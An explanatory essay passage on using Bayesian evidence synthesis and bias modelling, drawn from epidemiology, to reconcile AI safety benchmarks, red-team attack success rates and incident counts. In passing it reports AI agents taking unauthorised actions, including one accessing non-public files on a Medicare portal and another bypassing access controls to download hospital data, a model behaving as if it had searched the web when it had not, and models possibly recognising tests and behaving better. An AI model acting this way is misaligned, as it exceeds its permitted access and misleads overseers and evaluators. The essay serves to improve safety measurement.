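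The 2014 version also had bias parameters for the count of people with diagnosed HIV, which could be wrong because patients missed appointments, clinics under-reported or the same person was counted twice. The Polish model's sources also conflicted. In *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015) repeated their analysis with bias parameters to improve the fit, in case some of their data were unrepresentative.

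### Influenza cases that nobody counted

The 2009 influenza synthesis, by contrast, needed a bias parameter for an undercount. *Synthesising evidence to estimate pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 influenza severity in 2009–2011* (Presanis, Pebody and colleagues, 2014) estimated what share of infections in England led to hospital admission, intensive care or death. The number of infections was hard to estimate because many infected people never see a doctor.

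Two kinds of evidence were available on the number of people with symptoms. The Health Protection Agency, a public body, estimated it from visits to family doctors and from swab tests. Researchers could also estimate it from blood samples left over from unrelated medical tests. They could calculate the number of infections in the first wave from the rise in the share of samples with antibodies, then multiply it by the share of infections that cause symptoms, as suggested by earlier studies of seasonal influenza.

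In their 2013 paper, Presanis and colleagues tested whether these routes agreed, assuming the agency's estimates were complete. They split the model at the number of people with symptoms, with the blood tests on one side and the agency's estimates and the records of severe cases on the other. The conflict p-values were below 0.1 in the child age groups, and the conflict was clearest in babies under one. The tests were one-sided because the researchers already suspected the agency's estimates were too low.

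De Angelis and Presanis report that the model fitted badly for children aged 1 to 14 when it treated the estimates as complete. Converted from logarithms, the agency's figure for ages 1 to 4 was about 2,500 with symptoms in the first wave, while the model's was about 20,000. The deviance was 66.7, when about 1 would be normal. For ages 5 to 14, the agency's figure was about 18,000 and the model's about 127,000, with a deviance of 49.2. For babies, the deviance was close to normal at 1.3, even though the evidence for that group conflicted most clearly.

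The expanded model treats the agency's figure as a count of some fraction of the true cases:

expected count = detection fraction × true number with symptoms

The detection fraction had a flat prior between 0 and 1, so the agency could have missed any share of cases but could not have overcounted them. With the new parameter, the deviance fell to 0.92 for ages 1 to 4 and 0.82 for ages 5 to 14. The model's totals were now about 16,500 and 94,000, which implies that the agency had counted about 15% of cases in the younger group and 19% in the older one.

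The published figures for people over 45 look wrong. They show the agency's estimate far above the model's total, which an undercount can't explain, but they also show a near-perfect fit after the expansion. The figures for children don't have this problem.

The number of people infected remained uncertain despite the good fit, because once the detection fraction could take any value, the agency's estimates set only a rough minimum for the number of cases. The estimated total therefore depended more on the blood tests, which could also be biased. Samples taken after the second wave could contain antibodies from vaccination rather than infection. They may also have come disproportionately from people with existing illnesses, who were more likely to be vaccinated and perhaps to be infected.

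Presanis and colleagues therefore fitted four versions of the model for the first two waves:

1. The agency's estimates are complete, and the model uses no blood tests.
2. The agency's estimates are too low, and the model uses blood tests from before and after the first wave. This was the main analysis.
3. The agency's estimates are too low, and the model also uses the blood tests from after the second wave.
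4. The data are the same as in version 3, but the blood tests overstate infection.

Adding the later blood tests raised the estimated share of the population infected from 11.2% (95% interval 7.4% to 18.9%) to 28.4% (26.0% to 30.8%). The estimated number of deaths per 100,000 infections in the second wave fell from 9 (4 to 14) to 2.7 (2.4 to 3.1). Neither pair of intervals overlaps. The estimates with the later tests were much more precise, although the researchers had specific reasons to distrust those tests. Changing the prior on the share infected had little effect on their main conclusions.

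### Where knowledge of a bias comes from

One way to choose values for m and τ in a bias prior is to ask experts. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) reanalysed eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy. Only one was a randomized trial, and many compared treated women with women from an earlier period. The researchers asked experts about internal bias, which comes from a lack of rigour, and external bias, which arises when a study's patients, doses or outcomes differ from those the decision is about.

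*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* describes how such a session works. Three biostatisticians and an obstetrician judged the internal biases, and four people who knew the treatment judged the external ones. After discussing each study using a checklist, each assessor privately marked a range for every bias, intended to be twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. For a normal distribution, such a range extends about one standard deviation either side of the middle, so the midpoint gives m and half the width gives roughly τ. An assessor who thought a study badly exaggerated the treatment's benefit might mark 0.4 to 0.8. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.57, meaning that the flaw alone would multiply the measured risk ratio by 0.57.

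Assessors can also exclude a study without saying so. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which used the same procedure, gives the example of an assessor who considers studies of adults irrelevant to a question about children. The assessor would mark a very wide range, so the adult studies would have almost no weight.

In the pregnancy analysis, the bias adjustments by Turner and colleagues mainly made the combined estimate less certain. They moved it about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance, which made its interval about 1.7 times as wide.

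Analysts can rely less on opinion if others have already measured similar biases. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, which extends a 2009 model by Welton and colleagues, used 866 trials from 64 earlier meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis contained some trials with a low risk of bias and some with a high or unclear risk. Comparing the two groups shows how far a given kind of flaw tends to shift results, and the paper used this to predict the bias in a new trial with the same flaws. It left out missing outcome data, a suspected flaw, because earlier results from the same database had shown no sign that it changed the measured effects. This works only if the new trial resembles the old ones.

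Negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment can't affect, measure the bias in a source. Any apparent effect on them must be an error. Smith, Bu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis with Bias Correction*, studied the flu vaccine in five American health databases and used 93 such outcomes, including animal bites. The apparent effects on these outcomes give a mean and a spread for the bias in each database, which can serve as the prior for the bias when estimating the vaccine's effect on an outcome it might cause.

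For animal bites, the estimated bias differed between databases, but the databases gave similar results after correction. The researchers also created outcomes with a known effect, in which vaccination multiplied the risk by 1.5. Their estimates were about as accurate as those from an older correction method and had narrower intervals.

The method assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases for the controls. That could easily be false. Someone who feels faint after a vaccination may go to the doctor because they suspect the vaccine, but nobody goes to the doctor about a dog bite for that reason.

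Related systems can also supply information. Presanis and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by DuMouchel and Harris as an example of building such differences into a model. The paper combined studies of cancer in humans and other species. Its central assumption was that if one substance is twice as potent as another in one species, it will be roughly twice as potent in others. Results for substances tested in both people and animals show how well this assumption holds, and so how much weight to give an animal study when human data are lacking.

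Sometimes an analyst doesn't know whether a source is biased. *A Bias‐Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* handles this by giving each study a probability of being biased and a size for the bias if there is one. A study whose results are similar to the others' can then keep most of its weight.

### Which source is wrong?

Analysts can't learn which of two sources to believe by adding a bias parameter. In the hepatitis example, the survey and the hospital differ by about 2 percentage points. The model attributes the gap to the hospital because only the hospital has a bias parameter. If the analyst instead gives the survey a bias parameter with a very wide prior, the estimate of prevalence rises from 2.0% to 4.0%, and the model fits just as well. Statisticians call the bias non-identifiable, meaning that different values explain the data equally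 well.

Giving both sources a bias parameter doesn't help. If both priors have a mean of 0 and a τ of 1 point, the estimate is 3.0%, with an interval from 1.6% to 4.5%. Testing everyone who uses the hospital and surveying far more households would remove the sampling error, but the interval would still run from 1.6% to 4.4%. How much of the gap is attributed to each source depends on the analyst's prior, and more data of the same kind can't change that. An evaluator with one benchmark score and one red-team result would have the same problem.

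More sources help only if they provide information about the right quantity. The London model had twelve sources, but they couldn't show whether the survey of injecting drug use or the clinic sample was at fault. Removing either one improved the fit about equally, and so would giving either one a very wide bias parameter. De Angelis and colleagues describe conflict as a property of a network of evidence rather than of a single source.

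A more serious objection is that a free bias parameter can absorb any conflict, whatever its cause. With τ at 5 points, the hospital could have reported any prevalence from 0% to about 13% without the model showing a conflict with the survey's 2%. The model would treat a typing error in the hospital data as bias. De Angelis and colleagues warn of this and say the prior should ideally specify at least the direction of the bias, because otherwise the parameter may absorb all the unexplained variation without explaining any of it.

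The advantage of an informative prior is that it can turn out to be wrong. With m at 1 and τ at 0.4, the model predicts that the hospital figure will be between about 0.3 points below the survey's and 2.3 points above it. The observed gap of 2 points falls inside that range, but a gap of 3 points would fall outside it and give the analyst a new conflict to explain. The flat prior on the influenza detection fraction was a compromise, since it ruled out overcounting but allowed an undercount of any size.

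Statisticians reply that the expanded model needs checking too. Presanis and colleagues describe a cycle in which the analyst finds a conflict, looks for the reason, changes the model and then criticizes the new model in the same way. They also want sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with different priors and different sets of sources. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, published in November 2025, sets out a similar routine that starts by checking what the priors imply before any data come in. In its example, models with and without bias adjustment both reproduced the main features of the data, so fit alone gave little reason to prefer one to the other, even though the adjusted model allowed for more uncertainty.

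This reply is a convincing defence against hidden assumptions, but it doesn't make the bias identifiable. A sensitivity analysis can show that the answer depends on which source the analyst trusts. In that case, the analyst should report the range of answers or look for evidence about the sources. In the influenza study, the sensitivity analyses helped prompt Presanis and colleagues to seek background information on the people whose blood had been tested, so they could correct for how those people entered the sample.

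## What benchmarks, red teams and incident records each estimate

An analyst should find out what a source measured before giving it a bias parameter. The figure from the London drug clinics probably conflicted with the other sources because it described a different group of people. Many AI safety results likewise seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Some of these contradictions disappear, without any bias parameter, when the analyst writes an equation for what each source estimates.

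### One probability, three formulas

Let p be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. A benchmark of n prompts estimates the average of p over those prompts:

benchmark rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A red team usually makes several tries at each harmful goal and counts the goal as achieved if any try works. If the K tries are independent and each works with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For one goal, the team therefore estimates:

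probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The attack success rate is the average of this quantity over all the team's goals.

An incident database gives a count. If people send a model N requests in a year, and each harmful answer has a probability r of ending up in the database, then:

expected number of reports = N × p × r

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 for every request.

| Source | Conditions | Expected result |
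|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One answer per prompt | 0.1% of answers harmful |
| Red team | 1,000 tries per goal | 63% of goals achieved |
| Incident database | 10 million requests, 1 in 1,000 harmful answers reported | 10 reports |

All three results follow from the same p, although the red team's looks alarming and the other two look reassuring. An evidence synthesis with the right equations would show no conflict among them.

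In reality, p varies between requests, which affects red-team results differently from benchmark results. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of answering each request harmfully, while another always answers 1 request in 100 harmfully and never the other 99. Both would average 1% on a benchmark, but a red team with 400 tries per goal would achieve 98% of its goals against the first model and 1% against the second. An analyst can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how p is distributed across requests, and estimating that requires sampling several answers to each prompt.

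The red-team formula also has to change if the team learns between tries. Each try then has its own probability of success, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). A good team's later tries should be more likely to work than its early ones, so the result depends on the team's skill as well as on K.

All three formulas assume that the harm can be attributed to a single answer. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and point out that no single message in such a conversation has to cross a safety threshold. For this kind of harm, p would have to be a probability per user or per conversation, and few benchmarks are long enough to estimate that.

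### The number of tries and the judge's mistakes

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two attacks on the same model and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first attack drew 392 answers to each harmful request, and a scoring program picked the one most likely to count as a success. The second attack drew one answer per request. A request that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show whether the first attack is better.

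A repeat of part of the study tested how much the number of tries mattered, using 100 harmful requests and 49 answers to each under a range of settings. The average success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but under some of them the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose. Under those settings, the probability of success had fallen for many requests but risen slightly above zero for others, a change that the average did not show.

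Just repeating requests can produce a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, unaltered, to one of the safest models in that study. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had a success rate of 88% against the same model, though with a different judge.

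Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to break AI companies' rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. Counting answers to such requests as failures partly measures how readily a model discusses certain topics.

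The judge's mistakes also belong in the equation. Call the true success rate α, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches t, and the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags f. On average, the red team will report:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers at a true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate averages 0.60. For the second model, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate averages 0.46. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

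An evaluator who knows t and f can recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists correct for an imperfect blood test in the same way. For the first model, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. However, someone has to check a sample of each model's answers by hand to estimate t and f, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that researchers rarely do this separately for each model.

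False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge flags 1% of harmless answers, a benchmark will show a rate of about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the recorded failures will be false. Repeated tries make this worse. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a red team using it would record a success on 98% of its goals after 392 tries at each, even if the model never misbehaved.

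In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers from different studies if the protocols differed enough to change the estimand. A synthesis can compare such numbers by including K, t and f in its equations, but only if the red team recorded its tries and somebody checked its judge.

### How much a clean benchmark can establish

A benchmark with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low, but it also sets an upper limit on the plausible rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this limit for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. If the true rate were 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, a clean result would occur only 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is 0.57%.

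Kaur also defines an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between an acceptable and an elevated risk on a fixed testing budget. If a benchmark's purpose is to show that a model is safe, the best possible result is a clean sheet, so the likelihood ratio for a clean sheet sets the ceiling. The calculation compares a harm rate of p with a rate half as high, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratios for the higher rate are:

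no failures: [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

one failure: 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into the factor by which each outcome moves the odds.

| Higher rate (compared with half that rate) | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 toward the lower rate | 6.8 toward the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 toward the lower rate | 1.8 toward the lower rate |
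| 0.1% | 1.3 toward the lower rate | 1.5 toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 toward the lower rate | 1.9 toward the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 toward the lower rate | 2.0 toward the higher rate |

When harm is rare, a test with no failures provides almost no information, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate, which for this comparison is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts, or 0.133% (1 in 750) for 520 prompts. Below that rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a test with no failures.

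Above it, Kaur correctly calls zero failures the stronger evidence, but this is easy to misread because one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%. For example, a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure favours the 0.5% rate. The two outcomes favour different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

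Rarer harms require more prompts. A clean benchmark needs 458 prompts to move the odds tenfold toward the lower rate if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms that rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

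Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A benchmark with many similar prompts provides less evidence than its size suggests, and a stricter judge changes the rate. Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates and describes them as "defensible rather than authoritative". Kaur also works for APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company and so may have a commercial interest in how people value different tests. The mathematics is elementary, though, and easy to check.

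The limit of 0.57% also applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries on two measures of text similarity. On both, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. A model could refuse all 520 prompts and still fail often on requests that the benchmark doesn't cover. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

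Even when prompts are representative, it can be unclear whether a published rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 described a test of 328 prompts in which 4 produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. An evidence synthesis about users would need the rate per response, because users receive responses.

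### What an attack's failure is worth

An attack that fails can be much stronger evidence than a clean benchmark, depending on how the same attack would fare against other models. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio in favour of the unsafe model is:

after a success: q₁ / q₀

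after a failure: (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a success multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. Kaur calculates that one such failure provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a success raises the odds by a factor of only 1.06, and a failure lowers them by a factor of 1.5. If it breaks 90% of both, neither result changes the odds. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how much weight a campaign deserves.

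In the invented case at the start, the guesses were that the red team would break 90% of leaky models and 60% of tight ones. On those guesses, its success moved the odds toward leaky by a factor of only 1.5, while a failure would have moved them toward tight by a factor of 4. When a red team can break most models, its rare failures are stronger evidence than its successes.

Each trial is a whole campaign. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the previous answer, all 100 count as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or an independent run. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting such prompts as separate trials.

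These examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured q₁ or q₀ for the campaigns in them. The team can estimate q₁ by attacking a model it knows to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the results of attacking them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. An upper limit on q₀ is still useful because it gives a lower limit on how strongly a failed attack supports safety. The model under test may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. An attack that worked on the known unsafe model could then fail on an equally unsafe one, and its failure would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

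### Incident counts without denominators

The formula for incidents, N × p × r, has three unknowns, but a database supplies only one number. If the number of reports doubles, the model may have become twice as harmful, it may have twice as many users, or journalists may be twice as likely to report an incident. Mengesha and colleagues make this point, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

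Self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which all three factors are reasonably clear. Companies that test them on public roads have to report collisions, so r should be close to 1, and state records of the miles driven supply N. Abraham and colleagues found no comparable data for deepfakes. As a very indirect stand-in for use, they counted programmers' bookmarks of eight deepfake projects on the website GitHub and assumed that each bookmark's value halved every two years. They conclude that analysts can't work out exact risks from current incident reports, although experts could still judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established.

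**Underreporting.** Some harmful answers never reach an incident database because the user doesn't notice them. When OpenAI had AI judges review real conversations, the judges found some problems that users had apparently missed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of the incidents covered in the media are submitted to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. So r differs between companies, and comparing their incident counts can be as misleading as comparing attack success rates measured with different numbers of tries.

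Differences in disclosure make the comparison even less fair. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which AI agents misbehaved, drew 21 incidents from Anthropic's published safety documents and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers could reflect how much each company had published, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. The compilers add that they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

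A count can still set a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in a database as a lower limit on the true amount. Ten genuine reports from 10 million requests imply a rate of at least about 1 in a million, but they set no upper limit if r is unknown.

An incident count isn't even a reliable minimum if the database counts the same event twice or includes harm that the model didn't cause. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, according to Abraham and colleagues. Counting reports instead of incidents would have made the total more than four times as large. The number of reports isn't a good measure of public interest either, because one contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident.

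Conversely, one entry can represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found 2 entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the 12 entries, six described individual cases, three were composite accounts of wider problems, and three reported safety tests. A synthesis that treated all 12 as evidence from real use would count some test evidence twice.

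Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving incidents and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The most recent months will therefore look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by estimating how long reports usually take. If past records show that 40% of incidents reach the database within four months, then 8 known incidents from four months ago imply about 20 in total.

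OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show that incidents can be reported long after they happen, even when the developer is watching for them. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases in which its agents took actions nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September.

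An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to June 18. OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. A count of public incidents at the end of August would therefore have missed this breach.

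The agent in the Medicare case was a research model, and several of the other cases happened during training or testing, so the denominator N is the number of such runs, not the number of public requests. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. This should increase r, so the company could report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

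Monitoring software makes mistakes too. In one of the June cases, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, and the AI model grading its work didn't consistently flag this. The judge's error rates, t and f, therefore matter for incident records as well as for red-teaming.

Laws could reduce the delay, but only for some incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so the laws wouldn't shorten the months before a developer notices it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require public disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the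 watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover" earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Outside analysts may therefore see few new records even if developers obey the laws.

### Checking tests against real traffic

A developer can avoid the problem of reporting by grading a random sample of real conversations. The sample gives a direct estimate of p in ordinary use, subject to the judge's errors. The developer can also use it to check how well a pre-release test predicted that rate.

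Researchers at OpenAI predicted how often a new model would give harmful answers after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. The share of harmful replacements was their prediction. After release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes.

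The comparison test used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The comparison test did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, so it was a poor guide to changes in ordinary use.

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8.

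Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product. Two estimands can therefore differ even when the prompts are realistic, because p also depends on the tools and software around the model.

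The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the date. Within a single release, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it did between releases. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. A benchmark score from March and an incident count for the whole year could therefore differ even if both were accurate.

Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of its conversations and compared 19 failure rates with those in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains few conversations with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, and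 the errors for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

A synthesis can use measured errors like these to set the prior for a benchmark's bias parameter, much as the vaccine researchers used outcomes that a vaccine can't affect. But the errors come from one company's models, and the same AI graders scored both the predictions and the outcomes, so a grading mistake that affected both would not show up. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of data sharing. And a random sample rarely contains the rarest harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million will probably miss it.

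### When a red-team finding is only an example

Some people would object to describing red-teaming with a formula. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often aim to produce an "existence proof", an example of a harmful answer that shows such answers are possible. These teams choose their goals by hunch, change their approach constantly and may stop at the first success. They aren't sampling from anything, so it makes little sense to treat their finding as an estimate of p.

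This objection is right about many red teams. Kaur similarly distinguishes how often a model does something from whether it can do it at all. Suppose a red team gets a harmful answer and reproduces it, using a procedure that would produce a false finding 1% of the time. The result is 100 times as probable if the model can produce such an answer as if it can't. A clean benchmark result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on this question, however many prompts the benchmark contains, because a model capable of a very rare failure would usually pass too. So 520 refusals don't contradict one reproduced failure or give any reason to doubt it.

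A synthesis can still use the finding, even though it is not a rate. At a minimum, the analyst can rule out any version of the model in which p is zero for that request. This barely changes the estimate for ordinary use, because a request that nobody else sends contributes almost nothing to the average.

The finding is more useful for showing the analyst what to measure next. Suppose the team discovers that requests written in a certain unusual form often succeed. The analyst can add this form to the model as a separate group, as the HIV researchers did with women who inject drugs:

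contribution to p = share of requests in this form × failure rate for this form

A new benchmark of such requests can estimate how often the model fails on them, and a search of real conversations can estimate how common they are. If the model fails on half of these requests and they make up 1 in 200,000 of all requests, they add 1 harmful answer per 400,000 requests, or 25 a day for a chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day. The red team did not estimate either number, but its example gave researchers a reason to measure them.

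A record of the team's tries gives the analyst a little more information. If the team stops at its first success, on the Kth independent try, the likelihood is (1 − p)^(K − 1) × p. A first success on the 40th try gives a best estimate for p of about 1 in 40 for requests of that kind, with a very wide interval. The estimate is less reliable if the team changed its approach between tries, and if the number of tries is unknown, the analyst has only a single example. For a harm so severe that one occurrence would be unacceptable, that example may be enough for the developer to stop a release without knowing p.

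## Whether safety is a single latent variable

The harm rate p is one candidate for the quantity that all the sources share. A more ambitious analyst might choose the AI model's safety itself, and treat benchmark scores, red-team results and incident counts as three imperfect measurements of it. This would work only if the sources depend on one underlying property.

Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence for over a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces it to 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. The tools psychologists developed to test such claims also work on AI models.

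### Two tools from psychology

Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same table of answers. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's position on the latent variable, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates test-takers. On most safety benchmarks the test-taker is an AI model, the item is a harmful request, and refusing counts as a pass.

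Suppose a request has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with θ = 0 has a 12% chance of passing, and a model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance. A pass is therefore 7.4 times as probable for the second model. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6. The formula also assumes that a model's answers are independent once θ is known.

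The method can distinguish models with nearly perfect scores because it gives more weight to items that separate models well. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to a set of human-written attacks on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Their estimates of θ for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But they fitted each of their six benchmarks separately and argue that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one competence.

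Factor analysis tests whether several scores could depend on the same latent variable, called a factor. It starts from the correlations between scores across many test-takers. Each score has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Loadings can be negative, so two scores that move in opposite directions can still share a factor. But two scores with strong loadings can't be uncorrelated. If the observed correlations are far from the predicted ones, the analyst adds another factor.

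### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied both tools to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, using 5,067 items, then ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 models with complete data.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where values below 0.06 indicate a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers chose the three-factor model and named its factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

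| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
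| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

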